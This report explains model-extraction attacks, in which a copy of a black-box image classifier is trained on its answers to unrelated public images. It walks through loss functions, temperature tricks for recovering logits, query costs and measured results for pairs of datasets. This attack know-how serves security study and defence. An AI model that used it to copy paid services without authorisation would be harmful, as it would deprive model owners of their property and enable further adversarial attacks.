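# Copying an image classifier by querying it with unrelated public images: when it works and how it compares with generated queries

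## Copying a classifier through its answers

Model extraction, often called model stealing, means training a new machine-learning model to imitate an existing one using only the existing model's answers. Researchers have studied it most on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class on a fixed list. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. In this report, the target is the classifier under attack, and the copy is the model that the attacker trains on its answers.

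The attacker needs images to send to the target, ideally ones like those it was trained on, but these are often private or expensive to collect. The attacker can instead use a public dataset assembled for another purpose, even one unrelated to the target's task. For example, an attacker can send handwritten digits to a clothing classifier, record the garment class it returns for each digit, and train a copy on those pairs. This works far better for some pairs of datasets than for others. The main alternative is to train a second network that generates the query images during the attack.

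### What the target returns and what the attacker knows

A classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class a picture could belong to. Logits can be any real numbers, and the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), turns the k logits z into k probabilities that sum to one. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for trousers, dress and coat give probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The full list of probabilities is the soft label, and the most probable class, here "trousers", is the hard label. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so a clothing classifier assigns a probability to every clothing class even when the picture shows a digit.

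Soft labels help an attacker more than the top class alone. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows why for logistic regression, a basic two-class model. With d input features, the model has d + 1 unknown parameters. Each probability p that it returns gives one linear equation in those parameters, because log(p / (1 − p)) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. So d + 1 random queries are usually enough to solve for the whole model. The paper's attacks on larger models needed up to 100 times as many queries when the service returned only the top class. Image classifiers can't be solved this simply, but probabilities still help more. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews 44 papers and reports that every one that compared the two kinds of answer got better copies from probabilities.

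This is black-box access. Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users may download it and black-box if they can only query it. The usual commercial setting is machine learning as a service, in which a cloud platform hosts the model and typically charges per query (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The same attacker appears in current work on language models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists six classes of adversary, including a "query-only user" with black-box access and a query budget.

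The query budget is the maximum number of inputs the attacker may send, which is set by money, the service's rules or monitoring. The literature often confuses this limit with the number of queries an attack needs.

The attacker can choose any inputs within the budget and read the answers, but cannot see the target's parameters, architecture or training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) also assumed that the attacker does not know what the classes mean. Atli and colleagues re-examined that attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) and pointed out that it assumes the attacker gets a complete probability vector for every query, has unlimited computing power, and can freely use public pretrained networks as a starting point for the copy.

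A copy that starts from a network pretrained on a million photographs already has visual knowledge that the attacker did not have to obtain through queries. Yet 29 of the 47 papers surveyed by Oliynyk and colleagues do not report whether the copy started from pretrained weights or from scratch, which makes their results harder to compare with those of other papers.

### Why an owner would object

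Lost revenue is the most obvious reason. A customer who builds a copy can stop paying for predictions or open a rival service with lower fees. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Google in 2016 set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models that users offered to one another. At that price, 50,000 queries cost $25, and the customer then pays only for the computing needed to run the copy. The law offers limited help because, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, current legislation treats trained models as trade secrets, and that protection lapses once a model leaks.

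An attacker can also use a copy to prepare further attacks on the target. An adversarial example is an input with a small deliberate change that makes a classifier err. Such changes are much easier to find when the attacker can inspect the model's internals, so the attacker can look for them on the copy and then try them on the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this against a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, and it misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, write that a successful copy also makes it possible to recover training data.

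### Accuracy, fidelity and normalised accuracy

A copy can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share to which it gives the same class as the target, whether or not that class is correct. Both use test images from the target's own task, regardless of what the attacker used as queries.

If a target is right on eight of ten test images, a copy that repeats all ten of its answers has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Another copy could also be right on eight but make its two mistakes on images that the target got right. It would then disagree with the target on four images, so its accuracy would still be 80% but its fidelity only 60%. If the target's accuracy is a and the copy's is b, fidelity lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |a − b|. For two models that are both 95% accurate, fidelity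 can range only from 90% to 100%, so the distinction between accuracy and fidelity matters most when at least one of the models is weak.

An attacker who wants a free clothing classifier cares about accuracy, while one who wants to rehearse an attack has more use for fidelity. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), call task accuracy the easier goal because the copy need not match the target's mistakes. Perfect fidelity is hard to achieve with a copy that learns from examples. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and the training settings, and the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity.

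In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 copies of each of three classifiers and found that the copies reproduced the target's correct answers much more readily than its errors. A more accurate target is therefore easier to copy faithfully.

Because targets differ in accuracy, many papers divide the copy's accuracy by the target's. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, writes this normalised accuracy with a multiplication sign to distinguish it from absolute percentages. A copy at 0.90× is right on 85.5% of test images if the target's accuracy is 95%, but on 54% if the target's accuracy is 60%. Random guessing also scores above zero, at 0.11× against the 95% target when there are ten equally common classes.

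High fidelity also doesn't make a copy identical to the original. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied classifiers of census records and then made 5,000 slight variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. When predicting income with at most 3% of units off, they could find a variant that disagreed with the reference model on 8% to 10% of people. For between 20% and 74% of people, at least one variant gave a different answer. The first range is more informative, since a single differing variant among 5,000 is enough to count a person in the second. It shows that two copies with similar fidelity can decide up to a tenth of individual cases differently.

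### Where the queries come from

Papers sort attacks by how similar the attacker's images are to the target's training data. In the closest case, the attacker has some of the original training data or other images from the same source. Related data shares the task but not the source. For example, if the target was trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs described below, related data would include images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. Unrelated public images are less similar still, and a fixed collection of them is a public query set.

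The remaining sources of queries need no existing pictures. Random noise is easy to produce but mostly fails. Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, but their copies did not learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not resemble the inputs that the target normally receives. Oliynyk and colleagues mention a later noise-based attack that copied classifiers of handwritten digits but was ineffective on CIFAR-10. Generator-based attacks are the more serious option. They train a network during the attack to produce images from which the copy can still learn something.

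Papers often call these attacks "data-free", though the term is used somewhat loosely. For example, *Black-Box Ripper* (Barbalau et al., 2020) trains the copy on generated images, but its method also uses real images from a proxy dataset.

Unrelated data is the most common source. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, reports that 49% of the 44 papers use it, compared with 33% for original data, 27% for artificial inputs and 18% for related data. The shares total more than 100% because some papers try several sources. The paper's own table shows a narrower lead, with 19 papers (43%) using unrelated data and 14 (32%) using artificial inputs, though the order is the same. It is odd that so few papers use related data, since pictures of most everyday things are easy to find, and Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that attacks with such data may be the most threatening in practice.

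Images can be unrelated to the target's training data to different degrees, which the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does not distinguish. Data is in-distribution if it is the kind the owner trained the target on, and OOD otherwise. For a CIFAR-10 target, CIFAR-100 and MNIST are both OOD, even though CIFAR-100 has similar small colour photographs, with wolves and buses where CIFAR-10 has dogs and trucks, while MNIST has pale digits on a black background. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) calls an attacker in the style of *Knockoff Nets* "OOD-based" without separating such cases.

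*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) makes a more useful distinction, based on image content. Its "distribution-aware" attackers send images that share subject matter with the target's training data, and its "knowledge-limited" attackers send images that do not. This distinction is less clear in practice, because large public collections often contain some of the target's classes by accident. Oliynyk and colleagues classified such mixed cases as unrelated data because more than half of the images in each were unrelated. The two datasets are therefore a better guide to how hard an attack was than the label.

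### The datasets that recur

A few public benchmarks serve both as the target's training data and as query sets. The last column shows how many of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined have a target trained on each benchmark.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers with such a target |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, ten classes | 21 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags in exactly the format of MNIST, ten classes | 18 |
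| SVHN | Colour photographs of house-number digits from Google Street View, 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and size as CIFAR-10, with 100 other classes | 8 |
| GTSRB | Some 50,000 photographs of German road signs, 43 classes | 13 |
| ImageNet | In its usual version, about 1.3 million photographs of animals, plants and objects, 1,000 classes | outside the top six |

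ImageNet is used here mainly as a source of queries and for pretraining networks. All but two of the 47 papers attack a target trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10. This concentration on tiny images limits the evidence, and attacks on MNIST classifiers generally do better than attacks on harder tasks.

### From equations to generators

The first attacks on commercial prediction services needed few queries because the models were small. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a logistic regression model that classified digits from Amazon's service with 650 queries, and a decision tree from BigML's service with 1,150. They had trained both models in their own accounts.

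Papernot and colleagues turned to deep networks, whose parameters nobody can solve for in this way. They began with a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit, and trained a first copy on the target's hard labels. They then shifted every pixel of each image up or down by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the copy's score for the assigned class, sent the new images to the target and trained again. The method traces the borders between classes, which helps in finding adversarial examples, but the copies are mediocre classifiers. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, put their accuracy at little more than 80% on MNIST, an easy dataset.

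*Copycat CNN* dropped the seed images. It sent about 3.4 million photographs, mostly from ImageNet, to classifiers of facial expressions, of objects and of pedestrian crossings in satellite images. It kept only the hard labels, and the copies reached at least 93.7% of the target's accuracy. The conditions were favourable, because the target and copy had the same architecture and ImageNet photographs are not really unrelated to the task when the target classifies objects.

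A year later, Orekondy and colleagues showed that a copy also performs well when its architecture differs from the original's. They made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30 by training a model on the service's answers to random public images.

From 2020 onwards, researchers turned to generators, first in *Black-Box Ripper* and then in two 2021 attacks, MAZE and DFME ("data-free model extraction"). These attacks don't require a suitable dataset, but they need millions of queries where *Knockoff Nets* needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

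## How a public dataset is turned into training data for the copy

The attacker queries the target once for each public image, stores the image with the target's answer, and trains the copy on these pairs without further queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) sent at most 50,000 different images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained the copy for 100 epochs, or passes through the stored pairs. The copy therefore processed up to five million images, counting repeats, from at most 50,000 queries.

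### From digit to training pair

MNIST's handwritten digits are greyscale and slightly smaller than the colour images a CIFAR-10 classifier takes. To query such a classifier with them, Truong and colleagues rescaled the digits and repeated the grey values in all three colour channels. The resulting images have the right shape but still look grey.

The target returns ten probabilities for an MNIST image of a 7, just as it would for a photograph of a truck, even though none of its classes is a digit. The attacker stores these probabilities with the image. MNIST's own label, "7", isn't used, so the query images don't need labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues discarded the labels of their public images.

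A simplified target with only three classes, airplane, bird and ship, might return probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the 7.

### The training loss

Before training on this pair, the copy gives the same image 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Training needs a single number for how far apart the two answers are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where pᵢ is the target's probability for class i and qᵢ is the copy's:

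KL = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the three terms here are 0.659, −0.153 and −0.110, which sum to 0.396. The divergence is zero only if the two answers give every class the same probability.

Each training step changes the copy's parameters slightly to lower this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the copy's logits is qᵢ − pᵢ, here −0.4, +0.2 and +0.2, so the step tends to raise the airplane logit and lower the other two. If the copy later gives 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the loss falls to 0.023.

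Orekondy and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ · log qᵢ, which trains the copy in exactly the same way as minimising the KL divergence. The cross-entropy is larger by an amount that depends only on the target's answer (0.898 in the example), so the slopes are identical.

The copy can be trained on altered versions of the images sent to the target. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) sent each original image to the target once, then trained the copy mostly on random crops of it at lower resolution, paired with the target's answer for the original. This reduces computation and makes overfitting less likely, without requiring extra queries.

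### What a hard label leaves out

The procedure comes from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large "teacher" network trains a smaller "student" to match its outputs. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Cho and Hariharan explain that the probabilities are worth matching because an image with high values for several classes may lie close to a boundary between them. This applies to digits as well as photographs. If the target gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.6 for airplane and 0.3 for bird, its airplane logit is log(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 0.69 higher than its bird logit, and the copy has to reproduce that gap.

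A hard label keeps only the target's top class, "airplane". With ten classes it carries at most 3.3 bits, while a soft label has nine independent numbers. The hard label also distorts the target's answer, because the loss becomes −log q for the airplane class alone. A copy that matched the target perfectly would still have a loss of 0.51, and training would push its airplane probability towards 1, above the target's.

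Orekondy and colleagues show some of their object classifier's answers to ImageNet photographs. It put "tomato" first for three pictures from a query set with no tomato class, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.43 and 0.27. Its second choices were grapes, welding mask and dice. If the classifier had returned only its top label, the three answers would have been identical. The copy trained on such answers put "tomato" first for two of the three real tomatoes shown, but so few examples are weak evidence.

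For a target with 256 classes, a copy trained only on the target's top class for each image reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of a copy trained on the probabilities for all classes. The ratio was 0.91 with the two highest probabilities and 0.96 with the five highest, so most of the useful information is in the highest few probabilities.

Atli and colleagues found larger losses in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. With hard labels, the accuracy of their copy of a 200-class bird classifier fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, and that of their copy of a 256-class object classifier fell from 68.5% to 41.9%. Their copy of a road-sign classifier fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%. They attribute the losses to the number of classes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the copy of a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier lost 17.5 points, far more than the copy of the road-sign classifier, which has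 43 classes.

Services differ in how much they return to an attacker. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) assumes hard labels because many real services return only the top class. But in 2019, Atli and colleagues reported that Clarifai returned the top ten classes and Google Cloud Vision up to twenty.

### Temperature and logit recovery

Trained classifiers often put almost all the probability on one class. If the target returns 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 for the next digit image, the output is nearly a hard label, and the difference between the probabilities for bird and ship barely affects the loss.

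To address this, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) dividing all logits by a temperature τ greater than one before applying softmax. At τ = 5, the answer becomes 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. The copy's logits are also divided by τ before softmax, and the loss compares the two softened answers.

Softening also shrinks the gradients of the loss by a factor of about τ², so practitioners usually multiply the loss by τ² to compensate. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) still describes this as the convention. In distillation, the factor keeps the loss in balance with a second loss that uses the true labels. An attacker with unrelated images has no true labels, so the factor only keeps training steps similar in size when the temperature changes.

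The attacker seems to lack what this method needs, because the target returns probabilities and not logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so nobody can recover the logits with certainty. But the logarithm of each probability is the logit plus a constant:

log pᵢ = zᵢ + C, where C = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

C differs from image to image but is the same for every class. Zhu and colleagues proved that it does not affect the probabilities after temperature is applied. Dividing the log-probabilities by τ turns the constant into C / τ, and softmax cancels any constant that all classes share. The attacker therefore raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, which is how 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 became 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20.

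Zhu and colleagues call this the first demonstration that temperature works with black-box access. Truong and colleagues had already tried temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10, although they wrote the formula in terms of the target's logits. Zhu and colleagues went much higher, to 100 for in-distribution queries and 1,000 for unrelated ones. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the copy learned faster and ended up more accurate at 100 than at 1. At such temperatures both softened answers are almost uniform, and the loss, multiplied by τ², is close to

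(1 / 2k) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where k is the number of classes and a and b are the target's and the copy's logits, each with its own average subtracted. Very high temperatures therefore amount to matching logits directly, apart from their overall level.

Some losses depend on the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them. In their generator-based attack, Truong and colleagues minimised the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits, so an unknown constant added to every logit would count as an error in every class. They estimated the logits by subtracting the mean log-probability from each log-probability. This gives each logit minus the average logit, so it is exact only when the logits average zero. The clothing logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 in the earlier softmax example would be estimated as 0.97, −0.03 and −0.93, which have the right gaps but are each 1.03 too low.

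In real classifiers, the average logit seems to be close to zero. In the three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, it was within 0.00002 of zero and the recovery error was equally small, whereas uncorrected log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0. A likely reason is that the slopes qᵢ − pᵢ always sum to zero, so ordinary training does not push the average logit either way, and weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, then pulls it towards zero. Their attack on CIFAR-10 reached 88.1% accuracy with the correction and 73.2% without it.

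### Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets

The two attacks that established this procedure for deep image classifiers used it quite differently. *Copycat CNN* relied on a large number of images. It used hard labels for about 3.4 million, of which 123,403 came from Microsoft's COCO dataset and the rest from ImageNet collections. Correia-Silva and colleagues trained the copy, a standard VGG-16 network, for at most five epochs, starting from weights pretrained on faces for the expression task and on ImageNet for the others. They do not name the loss, but the standard one for hard labels is −log q, where q is the probability the copy gives to the returned class.

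The copies reached 83.0% on facial expressions, compared with 88.7% for the target; 94.0% on objects, compared with 95.3%; and 95.0% on pedestrian crossings, compared with 95.8%. Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained networks on smaller sets of relevant, correctly labeled images. The copies beat these networks by 11.9 points on objects, but by only 2.2 on crossings and 0.5 on expressions. The crossings result is the best evidence that unrelated queries work, since few ImageNet pictures look like satellite images, though that task has only two classes.

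One experiment copied Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. Labelling the whole query set with the API cost $342.07 and took almost four days. The copy reached 97.3% of the service's accuracy, but both scored low on the test faces, the service at 35.1% and the copy at 34.1%.

*Knockoff Nets* (2019) used far fewer queries and kept the soft labels. In the simplest version, Orekondy and colleagues drew 60,000 images at random, without replacement, from either ImageNet's 1.2 million images or about 550,000 Flickr photographs in OpenImages. (A second version chooses images adaptively.) They trained the copy by minimising the cross-entropy without raising the temperature. Both the target and the copy were ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives results for copies trained on the target's answers to its own training images.

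| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Target's classes also in ImageNet | Copy, ImageNet queries | Copy, OpenImages queries | Copy, target's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 42% | 75.4% (0.96×) | 73.6% (0.93×) | 82.6% (1.05×) |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 1% | 68.0% (0.89×) | 65.6% (0.86×) | 70.3% (0.92×) |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 15% | 66.5% (0.89×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 74.4% (0.99×) |
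| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 0% | 47.7% (0.82×) | 47.0% (0.81×) | 54.3% (0.93×) |

ImageNet contains only two of the bird classifier's 200 species, yet the copy made with ImageNet images came within 2.3 points of one trained on the target's own images. It needed ten times as many queries, because the target had only about 6,000 training images. Using OpenImages instead of ImageNet changed the normalised accuracy by at most 0.04, and Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large, diverse set of images would work.

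The results for eye disease are weaker than the 0.82× figure makes them look, because random guessing would score 20% on that test. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) rejects ImageNet-style queries for medical targets because the images are too different from medical scans. Its attacker collects public scans of the same type as the target's instead.

Atli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 ImageNet images and got similar results for objects (0.97×) and birds (0.91×), but only 0.75× for eye disease. They also tested how much the attack depends on pretraining. The copy reached 0.97× against a pretrained road-sign classifier, but 0.59× against a small five-layer network trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.93× and 0.73×. The small networks also had a different architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the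 effect of pretraining, but it shows that the original results came from favourable conditions. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and Baltz and colleagues used it in 2026.

### Where the procedure breaks down

Some targets return no answer for an unrelated image. The commercial service that Orekondy and colleagues copied described each face it found in a picture, so a picture without a face returned nothing. They had to use two collections of faces instead, so their experiment is not evidence that unrelated queries work. The Azure service did return answers for unrelated images, because in its cheaper version the user supplied the position of the face, and Correia-Silva and colleagues marked every picture as one large face.

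Even when the target answers every query, it may rarely or never return some of its classes. The Azure service returned "contempt" for fewer than 60 of the 3.42 million images, and the researchers dropped that class. With hard labels, a copy has few or no examples of such a class to learn from. Soft labels reduce the problem, since a class that never comes first still gets a probability, but they do not remove it. When Atli and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet photographs, few answers were "deer" or "horse", and the copy learned those classes worst. Its accuracy on horses was 79%, against the target's 96%.

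Evidence is mixed on whether balancing the stored pairs by returned class improves the copy. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reports better students from balanced sets, whether the images were noise, synthetic pictures or unrelated photographs. Correia-Silva and colleagues tried to match the target's own class proportions, but had to discard more than 40% of their images and saw no benefit. They suspected that this was because they had fewer images. Balancing probably helps when the attacker doesn't have to discard much data.

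Copying can fail with a narrow query set. When Atli and colleagues sent retina photographs to their other four targets, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

Temperature can correct overconfident answers only if the service reports enough decimals. An answer of 0.998, 0.0015 and 0.0005 becomes 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 when rounded to two places, and no temperature can restore the difference between the last two classes. The logits can't be recovered either, because zero has no logarithm. Orekondy and colleagues found that rounding to two decimals hardly mattered (the copy kept 0.99× of the accuracy it reached with unrounded answers), but their object classifier often spread its probability over several classes. The result may not hold for a target that puts nearly all its probability on one class for every image.

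The attacker also has trouble telling how accurate the copy is. They can hold back some of the stored pairs and check the copy on those, but if the public images show digits, this measures agreement on digits when the attacker needs accuracy on, for example, animals and vehicles. Published experiments use the target's own test set instead, which Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi state as an assumption in *MAZE*. Truong and colleagues tried four temperatures and two learning-rate schedules with their public query sets and reported the best accuracy, but an attacker without test images would not know which setting to keep. Such figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker should expect.

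Orekondy and colleagues had no existing test set for the commercial face service, so they built one by sending the service about 5,000 face images and screening its answers by hand. Their copies scored 0.76× to 0.82× on this test set. An attacker can build a test set this way only if they know what the target classifies and can find suitable pictures.

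## Measured results for different pairs of datasets

The best-known comparisons of public query sets come from three papers published in 2020 and 2021. Each paper introduces an attack with synthetic queries and uses public images and random noise as baselines. None was designed to find the best public set for each target, so their scores show how particular pairs of datasets performed, not the best that public images can achieve. In all three, the target returned soft labels.

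Truong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they kept each target fixed and changed only the images. They queried a CIFAR-10 classifier and an SVHN classifier with at most 50,000 different images from each set, and reported the best copy from their search over temperatures and learning-rate schedules. As a control, they sent Gaussian noise, in which each pixel's colour values are drawn independently from a normal distribution.

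Kariyappa and colleagues picked one public dataset for each of four targets and sent the target all of that dataset's training images (60,000 for MNIST, 50,000 for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). They trained every copy from random weights for 100 epochs. They generated their noise images with the Ising model, a physics model of magnets. Each pixel is black or white and tends to match its neighbours, so the images show patches instead of fine grain.

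In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) copied six classifiers with public images and with Gaussian noise. One recognises KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. Each copy had the target's architecture and trained for the same number of epochs whatever the source of its queries, but the number of queries could differ. The paper identifies only one of its public sets, the KMNIST images used against the MNIST classifier.

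The table gives accuracy on the target's own test images, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| Target and its accuracy | Public query set | Copy from public images | Copy from noise | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | CIFAR-100 | 93.5% (0.98×) | 10.0%, Gaussian | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | SVHN | 66.6% (0.70×) | 10.0%, Gaussian | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | MNIST | 37.2% (0.39×) | 10.0%, Gaussian | Truong and colleagues |
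| CIFAR-10, 92.3% | CIFAR-100 | 82.6% (0.89×) | 10.2%, Ising | Kariyappa and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 91.1% (ResNet-18) | not named | 48.7% (0.53×) | 11.7%, Gaussian | Yuan and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 91.9% (ResNet-34) | not named | 38.6% (0.42×) | 14.5%, Gaussian | Yuan and colleagues |
| SVHN, 96.2% | CIFAR-10 | 96.0% (1.00×) | 84.1%, Gaussian | Truong and colleagues |
| SVHN, 96.2% | MNIST | 89.5% (0.93×) | 84.1%, Gaussian | Truong and colleagues |
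| SVHN, 95.3% | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% (0.97×) | 51.9%, Ising | Kariyappa and colleagues |
| SVHN, 95.4% (ResNet-18) | not named | 74.8% (0.78×) | 50.7%, Gaussian | Yuan and colleagues |
| SVHN, 95.9% (ResNet-34) | not named | 82.0% (0.85×) | 61.0%, Gaussian | Yuan and colleagues |
| GTSRB, 97.4% | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% (0.92×) | 38.4%, Ising | Kariyappa and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST, 91.0% | MNIST | 47.3% (0.52×) | 62.9%, Ising | Kariyappa and colleagues |
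| MNIST, 99.1% | KMNIST | 99.0% (1.00×) | 72.2%, Gaussian | Yuan and colleagues |
| KMNIST, 95.7% | not named | 59.4% (0.62×) | 56.4%, Gaussian | Yuan and colleagues |

### Appearance matters more than subject

The clearest ranking of query datasets comes from Truong and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The copy reached 95.2% accuracy when they queried the classifier with its own training images, 93.5% with CIFAR-100, 66.6% with SVHN, and 37.2% with MNIST. With noise, it reached 10%, the same as guessing.

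CIFAR-100 is an unusually good match for this target because it and CIFAR-10 are both subsets of TinyImages, a much larger collection of small photographs. Someone attacking a classifier trained on a company's private images will rarely find such a similar public dataset. Truong and colleagues suggest that copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with a good public dataset may cost nearly as much as training one from scratch. Their CIFAR-100 result is poor support for this, because CIFAR-100 is free. The suggestion is more plausible when no suitable dataset exists and the attacker would have to collect one.

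SVHN and MNIST both show digits rather than animals or vehicles, yet SVHN gave a copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier that was 29 points better than the copy from MNIST. Like CIFAR-10, SVHN has shadows and cluttered backgrounds, which MNIST lacks. The results for the SVHN target show a similar pattern. CIFAR-10 shares SVHN's format and photographic look but not its subject, and it produced a copy only 0.2 points below the target. The copy made with MNIST was 6.7 points below the target, even though both datasets show digits. Kariyappa and colleagues also got a good copy of an SVHN classifier from CIFAR-10 photographs, at 0.97×.

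It's hard to say which aspect of appearance is responsible. Truong and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a public set can differ from the training data: image format, the kind of image, and the relation between images and classes. Most of their query sets differ in more than one of these ways. MNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in size, colour and subject, and is far less varied, so the 37.2% can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

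Datasets in the same format can contain similar or dissimilar images, as with MNIST, KMNIST and FashionMNIST. Querying the MNIST digit classifier with KMNIST's Japanese characters produced a copy only 0.14 percentage points less accurate than the target, the best result with public images in the *ES Attack* experiments. Querying the FashionMNIST clothing classifier with MNIST's handwritten digits produced a copy that was right less than half the time. Characters and digits are both made of pen strokes, whereas a coat or a bag is a large filled shape.

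Queries built from the target's own training images can work worse than public images. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested the earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues, which started with 100 of the target's training images and expanded them in six rounds of small pixel changes. The copies reached 17.2% on SVHN, 12.8% on road signs and 25.1% on CIFAR-10, far below the copies made with public photographs. Kariyappa and colleagues think the altered images stay too similar to the originals. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, if each round doubles the set, the attack ends with 6,400 images, while the public set has 50,000. On FashionMNIST, the attack still reached 62.7%, better than MNIST queries.

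Two pairs were tested in two papers, which gives some idea of how much the rest of the set-up matters. Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 queries gave 0.98× in one paper and 0.89× in the other, with about the same number of images. Copying an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 queries gave 1.00× and 0.97×. Truong and colleagues used different networks and reported the best of several training settings. A difference of less than about 0.1× between pairs from different papers could therefore come from the training procedure alone.

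A more recent experiment by Wang and Luan fits the same pattern. They copied a classifier trained on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes, by querying it with TinyImageNet200 (small everyday photographs) and TissueMNIST (images of kidney cells). The copies scored 37.06% with soft labels and 40.15% with hard labels. Both scores are well above the 11% or so expected from guessing if the classes were equally common, but the copies are too weak to replace the target. Hard labels don't usually do better than soft labels, but a three-point gap is too small to say much about labels in general.

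### Attempts to measure closeness

Comparing whole datasets gives only a few points, so Truong and colleagues also varied the distance in small steps. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with a public image, pixel by pixel:

query = (1 − λ) · target image + λ · public image

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the query changes from a CIFAR-10 photograph to a public image. At λ = 0.25, a pixel with the value 0.8 in the photograph and 0.2 in the public image becomes 0.65. Truong and colleagues ran the test once with SVHN as the public set and once with MNIST. In both cases, the copy's accuracy fell as λ rose and the queries moved away from the target's data.

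The experiment supports the view that distance itself makes the attack less effective, because the target, the attack and the two sources of images stay the same along each curve. A real attacker couldn't use this method, though, since it requires the private training images. λ is also a poor measure of the distance between real datasets, because no public dataset looks like these blends, in which the CIFAR-10 photograph remains partly visible. The same λ also has different effects for the two public sets. Blending with the black areas of an MNIST image only darkens the photograph, while an SVHN image adds other content across the whole frame.

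Yuan and colleagues tried a standard measure, the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of the values a network computes for them just before its final layer. A lower distance means the sets are closer. For the MNIST classifier, the distance was 275 for the public set and 500 for noise, and the public set gave a copy 27 points more accurate. For the KMNIST classifier, the distances were 1,074 and 1,499, but the public set's advantage was only 3 points. Both times, the source with the lower distance gave the more accurate copy, but the difference in distance did not show how much more accurate it would be.

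The same measurements for colour images are not usable because the rows for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ResNet-34 have identical values in all seven columns, which is almost certainly a copying error. These papers therefore provide little evidence that an attacker could calculate in advance which public set will work, even with the target's training images for comparison.

### An easy target can outweigh a poor match

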